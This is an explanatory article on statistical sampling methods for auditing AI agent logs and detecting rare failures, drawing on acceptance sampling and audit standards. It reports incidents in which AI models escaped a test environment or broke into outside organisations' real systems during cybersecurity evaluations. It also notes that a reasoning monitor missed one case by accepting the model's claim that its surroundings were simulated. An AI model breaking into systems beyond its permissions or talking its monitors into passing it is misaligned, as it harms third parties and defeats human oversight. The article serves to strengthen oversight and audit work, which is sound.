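# Sampling AI Outputs and Training Records for Audit, and Detecting Rare Failures

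## What an audit sample is and what it can show

An audit sample is a selection of records that someone reads to judge a much larger collection. Companies that build and run AI systems hold very large collections of logs of what the systems wrote and did, and of the documents and exercises developers trained them on. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each run can read about 12,000 in a working year.

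Financial auditors face the same difficulty, so they examine only part of the records. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, justifies this as a trade-off between the cost and time of examining everything and the harm that could follow from a wrong conclusion. For AI outputs, this trade-off justifies a more extensive search for break-ins to other people's computers than for clumsy sentences, because missing a break-in could do more harm.

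### Who samples AI systems

Developers check their own logs, often because something has gone wrong elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 past runs of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude got into the real systems of outside organisations.

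The AI agent that Anthropic used for that search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad as those four.

METR's part in this is an example of the second kind of audit, which outsiders carry out for people who don't want to rely on the developer's own account. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. It follows from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, under which an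 outside auditor should assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. One way to do that is to read logs that the company's monitors passed as clean and count what they missed. But the signatories did not settle what an auditor must test (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*), so the number of logs to read and the way to pick them remain undecided. Some states have gone further than the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions an Illinois law that requires safety audits and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

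Online platforms sample to learn how much harmful material reaches their users, whether a person or an AI system made it. They can't measure this by counting complaints, because users don't notice all the harmful material and don't report everything they notice.

### Where the methods came from

Most of the statistics these auditors can use comes from factories. In 1924 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, asked Bell Telephone Laboratories for help with a quality problem at its Hawthorne plant near Chicago. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the laboratories, responded with a memorandum dated 16 May. It contained a sketch of a modern control chart, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, part of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control chart plots a measured quantity over time, with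 limits that trigger an investigation when a point crosses them. Shewhart wanted to separate the ordinary variation of a process from changes with a cause worth looking for. Monitoring a process in this way is called statistical process control.

Two of Shewhart's colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, studied how to decide whether to accept a finished batch of goods when inspecting every piece costs too much. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) proposed a way to protect the buyer from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gave tables for everyday use. An inspector who knew the batch size and the usual quality of the product could look up how many pieces to inspect and how many defects to allow.

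The Second World War spread the method. Dodge and Romig wrote in January 1941 that the Bell System had already used their procedures extensively, so NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* can't be quite right in giving the US military's testing of bullets as the original application. But bullets do show clearly why sampling is needed, since test-firing a bullet uses it up. The wartime plans grew into a series of military standards, and *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) credits Dodge with a leading part in developing 105D. The US Department of Defense cancelled the last revision in 1995, but civilian standards still contain much the same procedures.

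Reading an AI log leaves it intact, whereas testing a bullet destroys it. Only cost and time stop an auditor from reading every log, and both fall when a machine does the reading.

### Units, failures, random samples and batches

The *unit* is the single thing the auditor samples and judges. It can be a message, an agent run (everything an AI agent does between receiving a task and stopping), a training document, or a training episode, which is one attempt at a task during training. The choice of unit changes the failure rate. If an agent sends 200 messages in a run and one contains a threat, the auditor counts one failure in one run when the unit is the run, or one failure in 200 messages when the unit is the message.

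A *failure* is a unit that meets a written definition of failure. Dodge and Romig assumed that an inspector would pass or fail each piece, but they knew that some verdicts are harder to reach than others. An inspector could measure whether a lamp was bright enough, but had to judge finish and appearance against a standard sample or what the trade commonly accepted as good workmanship. Most failures of AI systems also require judgment, since no gauge measures whether an agent acted recklessly. The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether a unit is a failure.

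Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspection never overlooks a defect, which is a risky assumption with AI. After its incidents, Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It found that they would have missed one of the three main cases, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

The *failure rate* is the share of units that are failures. In Dodge and Romig's illustration, an inspector tests 1,000 lamps and finds 10 too dim, so the failure rate is 1%.

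In a simple *random sample*, every unit has the same chance of selection. Dodge and Romig described numbering identical chips to match the pieces, mixing them thoroughly in a bowl, and drawing as many as the sample needs. A computer now does the drawing. Because nobody's hunch affects the selection, including the developer's and the auditor's, the auditor can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole collection.

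A *batch*, or lot, is a set of units produced under the same conditions that the auditor judges together. Dodge and Romig warned against combining goods that probably differ in quality because they were made from different materials or by different methods. For an AI agent, the conditions would include the model version, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. Suppose the developer replaces the model halfway through a month, and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. An auditor who treats the month as one batch will find a rate of about 1%, which is not the rate of either model.

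### A running example

In this fictitious example, a company logs 2,000,000 agent runs a month and can pay for 3,000 human reviews. The agent's failures can be minor, such as getting a detail wrong in a summary; serious, such as deleting a customer's file without asking; or catastrophic, such as breaking into an outside system.

| Kind of failure | Failure rate | Failing runs a month | Expected number in a random sample of 3,000 |
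|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 30 |
| Serious | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.03 |

The auditor does not know the failure rates and has only the sample to go by. The last column is each failure rate multiplied by 3,000. An expected number of 0.03 means that an auditor who drew a fresh random sample every month would find a catastrophic run about once every 33 months, during which the agent would have produced about 670 of them.

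### Two meanings of "tail"

People who work on AI safety often say that the trouble lies in the tail of a system's outputs. They may mean the rarest outputs or the most severe ones, and the two are easy to confuse. In the running example, the worst failures are also the rarest, but this need not be true of other systems.

A smaller invented case shows the difference between rarity and severity. An assistant answers 10,000 questions for a pharmacy. One answer is in Latin, for no reason that anyone can find, and 300 answers recommend too high a dose. The Latin answer is very rare and harms nobody. The wrong doses are the most severe failures in the log, although at 3% of the answers they are not rare. An auditor who searched for the most unusual outputs would find the Latin answer, while one who read a few hundred answers at random would almost certainly find some of the wrong doses.

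Anthropic's incidents were both rare and severe, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude breaks into systems in general, because the runs were hacking exercises without the released models' safeguards, and four of the six were repeats of one exercise, all against the same company. Still, the figure suggests that planning for a catastrophic rate of 1 in 100,000 is not far-fetched.

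### Three aims that need different samples

An auditor may want to estimate a failure rate, decide whether to accept a batch, or find at least one failure. A sample that suits one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

To estimate a rate, the auditor needs units drawn at random from the whole log, and enough of them to include several failures. In the running example, 3,000 reviews are plenty for the minor failures. Most months the sample would contain between 20 and 40 of them, and the auditor would correctly estimate a rate near 1%. The sample is too small for the serious failures. It could easily contain one in one month and six in the next, with no change in the agent. About one month in twenty it would contain none, although there were 2,000 in the log. A sample without any failures, called a *clean sample*, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

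Deciding whether to accept a batch takes less information than estimating its failure rate. The auditor may only need to know whether a new version of the agent is good enough to release, or whether a delivery of training documents is good enough to use. Dodge and Romig were explicit that they used the number of defects in a sample to choose an action, not to estimate the quality of the batch. One of their plans is for batches of 1,000 pieces, where the buyer wants protection against batches with 3% or more defective. The inspector checks 170 pieces, accepts the batch if no more than two are defective, and otherwise inspects all the rest. The inspector accepts the batch whether the sample contains no defects or two, although as estimates the results would be 0% and 1.2%. The important property of such a plan is how often it leads to a wrong decision. Dodge and Romig chose this one so that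 a batch with 3% defective would be accepted at most one time in ten. The plan's *operating characteristic curve* gives the chance of acceptance at each failure rate.

Discovery sampling aims to find at least one example. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explains it with a contaminated building. The inspector divides the surfaces into equal squares and calculates how many to test at random to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one contaminated square if 1% are contaminated. The same calculation works for any finite collection, including a set of agent runs. It is also essentially the calculation behind an acceptance plan that allows no defects, so an auditor could easily mistake discovery and acceptance for the same task.

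They differ because someone who only wants an example need not draw at random. In the running example, a random sample of 3,000 runs has about a 3% chance of containing a catastrophic one. If there is any reason to think that break-ins involve contact with an unfamiliar outside address, an auditor would do much better to read the runs with such contact first. Anthropic searched in roughly this way when it restricted its first review to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A handful of runs was enough to show that such failures happen, to warn the organisations concerned and to start working out why. But the auditor cannot report the share of failures among the suspicious runs as the failure rate of the whole log, because that share depends on how well the suspicious runs were chosen.

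An auditor perhaps shouldn't rely on a sample at all for some failures. Dodge and Romig made an exception to sampling for characteristics that are vital to the working of the product, where inspecting every piece is feasible. In 1941, feasibility depended on how many pieces people could check by hand with a gauge in a day, but for an AI log it depends largely on how far the auditor can trust a machine to read it.

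## Choosing what to sample and how to select it

Before reading any runs, an auditor has to determine what counts as a failure, what the sampling unit is, which list to sample from, what that list leaves out, and how to select from it. A larger sample won't correct a mistake in any of these.

### Defining a failure

In the running example, deleting a customer's file without asking is a serious failure, but that definition is too vague to grade by. Suppose a customer tells the agent to tidy a folder and the agent deletes four old drafts. One reviewer will call this a failure, and another will think the customer asked for it. If reviewers decide such cases as they come up, their decisions will drift, and the agent may appear to have changed when only the grading has.

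Financial auditors have the same problem. The UK regulator, the FRC, publishes its edition of the international standard on audit sampling as *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). In it, the FRC expects auditors to understand what an error is clearly enough to count all the relevant cases and only those. For example, an auditor may ask a company's customers to confirm what they owed on a given date. A customer who paid just before that date, but whose payment arrived just after it, will disagree with the company's records. The records are still right, so the auditor should not count this as an error. For the agent, the auditor might define a deletion as a failure unless the customer named the file or asked for everything in the folder to be deleted.

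The definition of failure also affects the measured failure rate. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, who flags borderline outputs, will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. Failure rates from two developers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same definition.

Some runs will be impossible to grade because part of the record is missing. The FRC allows the auditor to replace a sampled item only when the check doesn't apply to it, as with a voided cheque in a test of payment approvals. If the check applies and the auditor has no way to carry it out, the item counts as an error. The auditor can therefore replace a run that the user cancelled before the agent did anything, but not one whose list of commands has disappeared. The PCAOB would also have the auditor consider what the missing list implies about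 management's honesty.

This rule is awkward when failures are rare. If 1 log in 200 is incomplete, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 incomplete logs, compared with about 3 expected serious failures. The auditor would do better to report two rates, one that counts runs with incomplete logs as failures and one that excludes them.

### Choosing the unit

Kaur shows how a careless choice of unit can make a result unusable. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate that matters to users is the rate per response. The four flagged prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, so we can only tell from the published figures that this rate is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

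The sampling unit should be large enough for a reviewer to recognise the harm. A command that deletes a file looks harmless unless the reviewer also sees that the customer forbade it forty messages earlier, so the run is a better unit here than the message. Even the run is too small when a user spreads an attack over several sessions. Kaur makes a similar point about experts who test a model by attacking it. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has carried out one trial, because the attempts depend on one another.

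### Building the list and finding what is missing from it

The *sampling frame* is the list of units from which the auditor draws. A random draw from an incomplete list describes only the units on that list. For example, a random draw from the transcripts found in the first search could not have revealed Anthropic's fourth break-in, which was in transcripts that search missed.

The PCAOB warns that auditors can't find omitted entries by sampling the recorded ones. To look for purchases missing from a company's books, an auditor can start from later payments and trace them back. To look for missing sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents. An auditor of agent logs can likewise start from records that other systems keep, such as bills for computing time, access records of services the agent used, or a storage system's list of deleted files. If the auditor picks 200 deletions by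 the agent's account and can trace only 197 to a logged run, about 1.5% of the deletions happened outside the log, and the auditor should find out why before going further.

The missing runs are unlikely to be typical, since they may be runs that crashed or runs for customers who refused logging. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that an organisation can track AI use on a developer's own machine only through volunteers, internal audits, close monitoring of the machine, or software that guesses whether an AI wrote something.

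A frame can also contain units that don't belong in it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). They removed 1,044 from a set labeled "human-authored" after manual checks showed that automated agents had made them.

### Ways of selecting

An auditor can use a sample to estimate something about the whole log if every run had some chance of being selected and the auditor knows what that chance was. The chances can differ. A run that was twice as likely to be selected as another counts half as much in the estimate.

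| Method | How the auditor would pick about 3,000 of 2,000,000 runs | Does it support a failure rate for the whole log? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | A computer draws 3,000 run numbers | Yes |
| Systematic | Start at a random run, then take every 667th | Yes, unless the log repeats in step with the interval |
| Stratified | Divide the log into groups and draw at random within each | Yes, after weighting each group by its size |
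| Size-weighted | Give larger runs a proportionally larger chance | Yes, after correcting for the unequal chances |
| Haphazard | Pick runs without any system | No |
| Block | Read every run from one stretch of time | No |
| Judgement-based | Pick the runs that look suspicious | No |

*Systematic selection*, such as taking every 667th run, is convenient, but it can badly skew the sample if the log has a repeating pattern. For example, if a pipeline repeats the same 29 tasks in the same order, every 667th run is the same task, because 667 is 23 times 29. The auditor then learns nothing about the other 28 tasks. Shuffling the list first prevents this.

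*Stratified selection* is useful when the auditor knows roughly where the failures are. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the standard, describes the purpose of stratification as making the items within each group more alike, so that a smaller sample is enough. Suppose that 100,000 of the month's runs had permission to delete files and accounted for 1,500 of the 2,000 serious failures. The auditor reads 1,500 runs from this group and 1,500 from the other 1.9 million. The sample will contain about 23 serious failures, compared with about 3 in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing 23 by 3,000 gives a rate of nearly 0.8%, about eight times the true rate. The correct method is to estimate the number of failures in each group separately and add the two estimates.

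The typical error of that estimate is about 860 runs, against 1,150 for a simple random sample of the same size. Most of the remaining error comes from the runs without permission to delete, where a single failure in the sample stands for more than 1,200 in the log. The auditor could reduce the error a little further by moving some reviews back to those runs.

Accountants know *size-weighted selection* as monetary-unit sampling. The auditor draws individual euros from the accounts and examines the invoice each euro belongs to, so an invoice for €10,000 is a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for €100. In an agent log, the auditor could draw individual commands and read the runs they belong to. This favours long runs, in which the agent had more opportunities to go wrong, but it is a poor way to find a short run in which the agent wiped a database with one command. Similarly, in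 accounting, recording an invoice at a tenth of its true value makes it less likely to be selected.

*Haphazard selection* looks random, and financial auditors may use it if they make no statistical claim. IAASA rules it out for statistical sampling because nobody knows each item's chance of being selected. People who pick AI logs this way probably avoid the very long ones. *Block selection* fails because neighbouring items tend to be alike.

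### Why 3,000 reviews may be worth only 810

Runs from the same session, user or prompt template (a standard text with blanks to fill in) also tend to be alike. If the agent misunderstands a customer's filing system in one run, it will probably do so again in the next. A reviewer therefore learns less from reading both than from reading two unrelated runs.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to texts by the same person. When the groups are about equal in size, it is approximately

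1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of sampled units in each group and r is the correlation within groups, meaning the share of all the variation that lies between groups. If r is 0, runs from one session are no more alike than any others, and nothing is lost. If r is 1, the runs in a session all fail or all succeed, so reading ten of them is no better than reading one.

Suppose the auditor picks 300 sessions at random and reads 10 runs in each, and runs in the same session have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 3,000 reviews give about as much information as 3,000 / 3.7, or about 810, independent ones. The margin of error is nearly twice what the auditor would calculate by treating the reviews as independent.

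This loss depends on how the auditor draws the sample. If every session has 10 runs and the auditor draws 3,000 single runs at random from the 2,000,000, only about 20 pairs of runs will share a session, and the design effect is practically 1. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the principle that the need for a correction depends on the sampling method, not on correlation alone. Reading whole sessions can still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who understands a session can review its other runs quickly. With these numbers, it takes less time to reach the same precision if the average time per run is below about 27% of the time for an isolated run.

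When runs come in groups, sampling more groups is better than sampling more runs from each group. Anglin considers a researcher who can label 400 texts by hand to check a classifier that is right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between texts from the same person. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points with 10 texts from each person and 9.3 points with 50 from each.

Sometimes the auditor can't avoid grouped prompts, because the developer built the safety test from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, so the test is as precise as one with less than a third as many independent prompts. For such tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a value.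 These usually need at least about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*.

For rare failures, the figure of 810 is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. But at the same failure rate, grouping certainly makes a clean sample more likely. If the 20 catastrophic runs in a month came from four sessions, an auditor who read whole sessions could find them in only four places, rather than 20. This is a realistic worry, since four of the six failing runs in Anthropic's first review were repeats of one exercise.

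### How financial auditors combine random and targeted selection

Under PCAOB's standard, auditors examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept the risk of sampling, such as any single item whose error could exceed the tolerable total, and sample from the rest. In PCAOB's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 in overstatements, which projects to $60,000 for the whole list. The auditor then adds the errors from the fully examined items without projecting them. Likewise, if only 150 runs in the month gave the agent full control of a customer's database, an AI auditor could read them all.

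If several errors in the sample have a feature in common, such as a location or a period, the FRC suggests that the auditor may examine every item with that feature. The FRC allows auditors to dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made them highly certain that the rest of the population is unaffected. By that rule, a developer who blames a break-in on a one-off misconfiguration would have to search for other cases before leaving it out of the projection.

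### How teams choose which AI-written code to review

Software teams already have more AI output than people can read, so their habits suggest what happens without a sampling plan. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61%, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%, though some may have read code without leaving a comment. People did not seem to neglect AI-written code in particular, since in projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, they took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. However, about a quarter of their comments on the agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2% on human code.

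Bodkin and colleagues found much higher rates among accepted (merged) pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, although this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. It was below 30% for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. Comments per line of code fell by half or more between early 2024 and mid-2026, so a recorded review may now involve less reading than it did.

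For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Two thirds wanted an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they would look at it. The most common reasons for postponing a review were a vague description (65%), a large change that wasn't clearly divided into parts (51%) and missing tests (51%). These are sensible ways to save effort, but they bias the sample of changes that people read towards small and tidy ones. The failure rate in that sample probably understates the rate among all the changes that agents propose, though some of the postponed changes will never enter the product.

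Meta uses risk to decide which code changes need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets some changes skip that review, based on who or what wrote the change, a predicted risk score and an AI reviewer's verdict. Some sources of AI-written changes also need a clean record over the previous 60 days, and a person always reviews code that falls under financial-reporting law. The system had put through more than 331,000 changes. Engineers later reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common.

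These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. The system is designed to pick the safest changes, so we would expect lower rates even if human review helped a great deal. Reversals and incidents also include only the failures that somebody noticed. Meta could estimate how many went unnoticed by having people read a random sample of the changes that skipped review.

### Dividing the 3,000 reviews

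Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of whether researchers understand the work that AI does for them. They would choose some projects at random and others because they show signs of risk, and report the two sets of results separately. The same division suits the running example, where a reasonable plan is to use 2,000 reviews for a random sample of the whole log and 1,000 for targeted reading.

The auditor can use the random part to draw conclusions about the whole month. It will contain about 20 minor failures, enough to estimate their rate to within about 0.44 percentage points. Selecting all 3,000 reviews at random would have narrowed that to 0.36, so the auditor loses little precision. The random part will contain about two serious failures on average, but none in one month out of seven. It has only a 2% chance of containing a catastrophic failure.

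For the targeted part, suppose 10,000 runs a month involve contact with an unfamiliar outside address, and these include 15 of the 20 catastrophic runs. If the auditor draws 800 of the 10,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one catastrophic run is 71%. Because the draw is random, the auditor can also estimate the group's failure rate, though not that of the other 1,990,000 runs. One catastrophic run among the 800 would suggest about 12 in the group, with a wide margin of error.

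Reviewers can use the remaining 200 reviews to follow hunches, such as by looking into an odd complaint or reading the neighbours of a run that went wrong. These runs can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but if reviewers find something new, the auditor can group the runs that share its features and sample from that group at random the next month.

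## How large a sample must be to catch a rare failure

If an auditor samples at random from a complete list of runs, the chance of finding a failure depends on how common failures are and how many runs the auditor reads.

### The chance of seeing at least one

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of runs in the sample. A single random run has a chance of 1 − p of being free of failure. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n runs are free of failure is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever remains:

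1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the auditor in the running example spends all 3,000 reviews on a random sample. The chance that the sample contains no serious failures is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The chance that it contains no catastrophic failures is 0.99999^3,000, or about 97%, so the auditor has about a 3% chance of catching one of those.

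The same formula gives the sample size. If the auditor will accept a chance b of missing every failure, then

n ≥ ln b / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For b = 5%, ln b is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The auditor therefore needs about 3/p reviews, which is 300 for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 3,000 for 1 in 1,000 and 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. Greater certainty is cheap by comparison. Going from a 95% to a 99% chance of detection takes only about half as many reviews again.

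### When the log is finite

This formula treats the log as endless. But auditors never read the same run twice, so each clean run they read slightly raises the share of failures among the rest. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) gives the exact probability for sampling without repeats. If D of the N runs in the log are failures, the chance that a sample of n runs misses them all is the number of ways to choose n runs from the N − D clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from all N.

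Nuclear inspectors use a simpler approximation when they check whether anyone has removed material from a store. Each failing unit has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If we treat the D failing units as independent, the chance that all of them stay out is (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to b gives the formula in Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann's *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*:

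n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/D))

The approximation errs toward a larger sample than necessary, because if one failing unit is outside the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula reduces the sample by at most three items in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 catastrophic runs among 2,000,000, an auditor must review about 278,000 runs. This is 7% fewer than the formula for an infinitely long log gives, but about 93 times the monthly review budget. At ten minutes a run, one reviewer would need 23 years to review one month's sample.

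The correction matters more when failures are few. If the log contains only one failure, D is 1 and the auditor has to read 95% of the log for a 95% chance of finding it. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts was fairly close to this case. If its four incidents took up seven transcripts (six for the first three incidents and one for the fourth), a random sample would have needed about 167 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in tests that a single outside partner had built. Someone with a reason to suspect that partner's tests could have started with those tests and read far fewer transcripts.

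### What a clean sample proves

Doctors face the reverse problem when a surgeon has performed 100 operations without a disaster and wants to know how high the risk could still be. The usual answer is the *rule of three*, which goes back to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After n cases with no failures, the rule takes 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true rate, because a rate above 3/n would produce no failures in n cases less than 5% of the time. The surgeon can rule out a risk above 3% with 95% confidence, but not a risk of 2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

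The exact version is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. For a clean sample, it is the rate U at which (1 − U)^n equals α, the accepted chance of error. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the result:

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

With ten clean reviews and α = 5%, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%. With 3,000, both give 0.1%. Software that reports a two-sided interval can cause a bigger discrepancy, because it allows only 2.5% for error on the upper side. The bound for 3,000 clean reviews is then about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000, so the auditor should state whether the report uses a one-sided or two-sided interval.

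A bound of 1 in 1,000 still allows up to 2,000 failures in the month's log. Plant-health inspectors face the same limitation when they check shipments for pests. According to guidance from NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, sampling can show at a known level of confidence that infestation is below a specified level, but it can never prove that a pest is absent.

A 95% confidence bound doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it, because that probability depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before reading anything. The bound isn't an estimate of the rate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later decisions. If the auditor finds no failures in 3,000 reviews of the old agent and 300 of its replacement, the bounds are 0.1% and 1%. Anyone who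 took these for estimates would think the replacement fails ten times as often, when the bounds differ only because the auditor has reviewed less of its work.

Multiplying upper bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a break-in requires two independent events, an attempt by the agent and a filter failure, and that separate tests of 3,000 trials found no attempts and no filter failures. Each test gives a 95% bound of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 1,000,000. But if both rates were really 1 in 1,000, both tests would come out clean only about once in 400 tries. Among pairs of rates that would still produce two clean tests 5% of the time, the pair with the highest product is 1 in 2,000 for each, so the correct 95% bound on the break-in rate is 1 in 4,000,000.

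### When the sample contains a failure

One failure in the sample considerably increases the sample size needed to show that the failure rate is at or below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control programs that learned by trial and error, illustrates this with a simulated robot. Showing with 90% confidence that the robot fails in at most 5% of episodes takes 45 episodes if none fails and 77 if one does. In the running example, showing with 95% confidence that serious failures are no more common than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 reviews if none finds a failure and 4,742 if one does.

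An auditor who finds one failure in 2,995 runs, then extends the sample to 4,742 and passes the agent if no more turn up, gives it a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent will pass 7.6% of the time, when the auditor meant to allow 5%. Some bounds remain valid however often the auditor stops to check the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such bounds to test software and reports that they require a small multiple of the ordinary sample size.

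### One run and many attempts

Even if an agent rarely fails on any single attempt, it can be likely to fail at least once over many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tests in which evaluators divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into ordered steps. The evaluators start the agent from a prepared position at each step and count how often it succeeds.

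Suppose a task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten trials of each. How much this proves depends on whether a failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning. If it does, the results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, where each try at a step counts as one attempt. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

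An agent that starts over each time needs four successes in a row. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp^4. An agent that saves its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is roughly (Bp)^4/24, which grows much faster with B. Both estimates assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the prepared position, which the tests do not check.

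### How much public safety tests can show

Developers often test a model on a public set of prompts before release and report how many answers were harmful. Kaur applies the formula (1 − p)^n to eight such sets to get the false-certification probability, which is the chance that a model with harm rate p gives no harmful answers to n prompts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% for AdvBench, which has 520. Such a model would still pass the largest set, which has 2,100 questions, 12% of the time. That set is also multiple-choice, which isn't much like real use. At a rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the probability below 5%, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

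Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either p or, if the developer's safety work succeeded, half of p. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, so it should reduce the odds of the higher one. The odds are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

| Aim of a clean test | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
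|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the stakes. A regulator who initially considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last row.

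Kaur calculates that a clean result from 100,000 trials would halve the odds that the failure rate is about 1 in 72,000 rather than half that. For rarer failures, it would lower the odds by less. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger test sets for these rarer harms, which include the catastrophic failures in the running example, and rely on other kinds of evidence. With only 3,000 reviews, the limit is about 1 in 2,200, and a clean sample would lower the probability that the catastrophic rate is 1 in 100,000, rather than half that, from 50% to 49.6%.

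The argument is sound, but the ceiling of 100,000 trials is a choice. Anthropic's search covered nearly 5,000 times as many transcripts. If a machine can read transcripts accurately enough, which is a demanding requirement, the lowest failure rate an audit can detect falls in proportion to the number read.

More encouragingly, the table shows that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur calculates that this is 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer would provide, measuring evidence by the logarithm of the change in the odds. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a single harmful answer at that rate would also favor the safer model. The worse model would be expected to produce about five harmful answers, and the safer model two or three.

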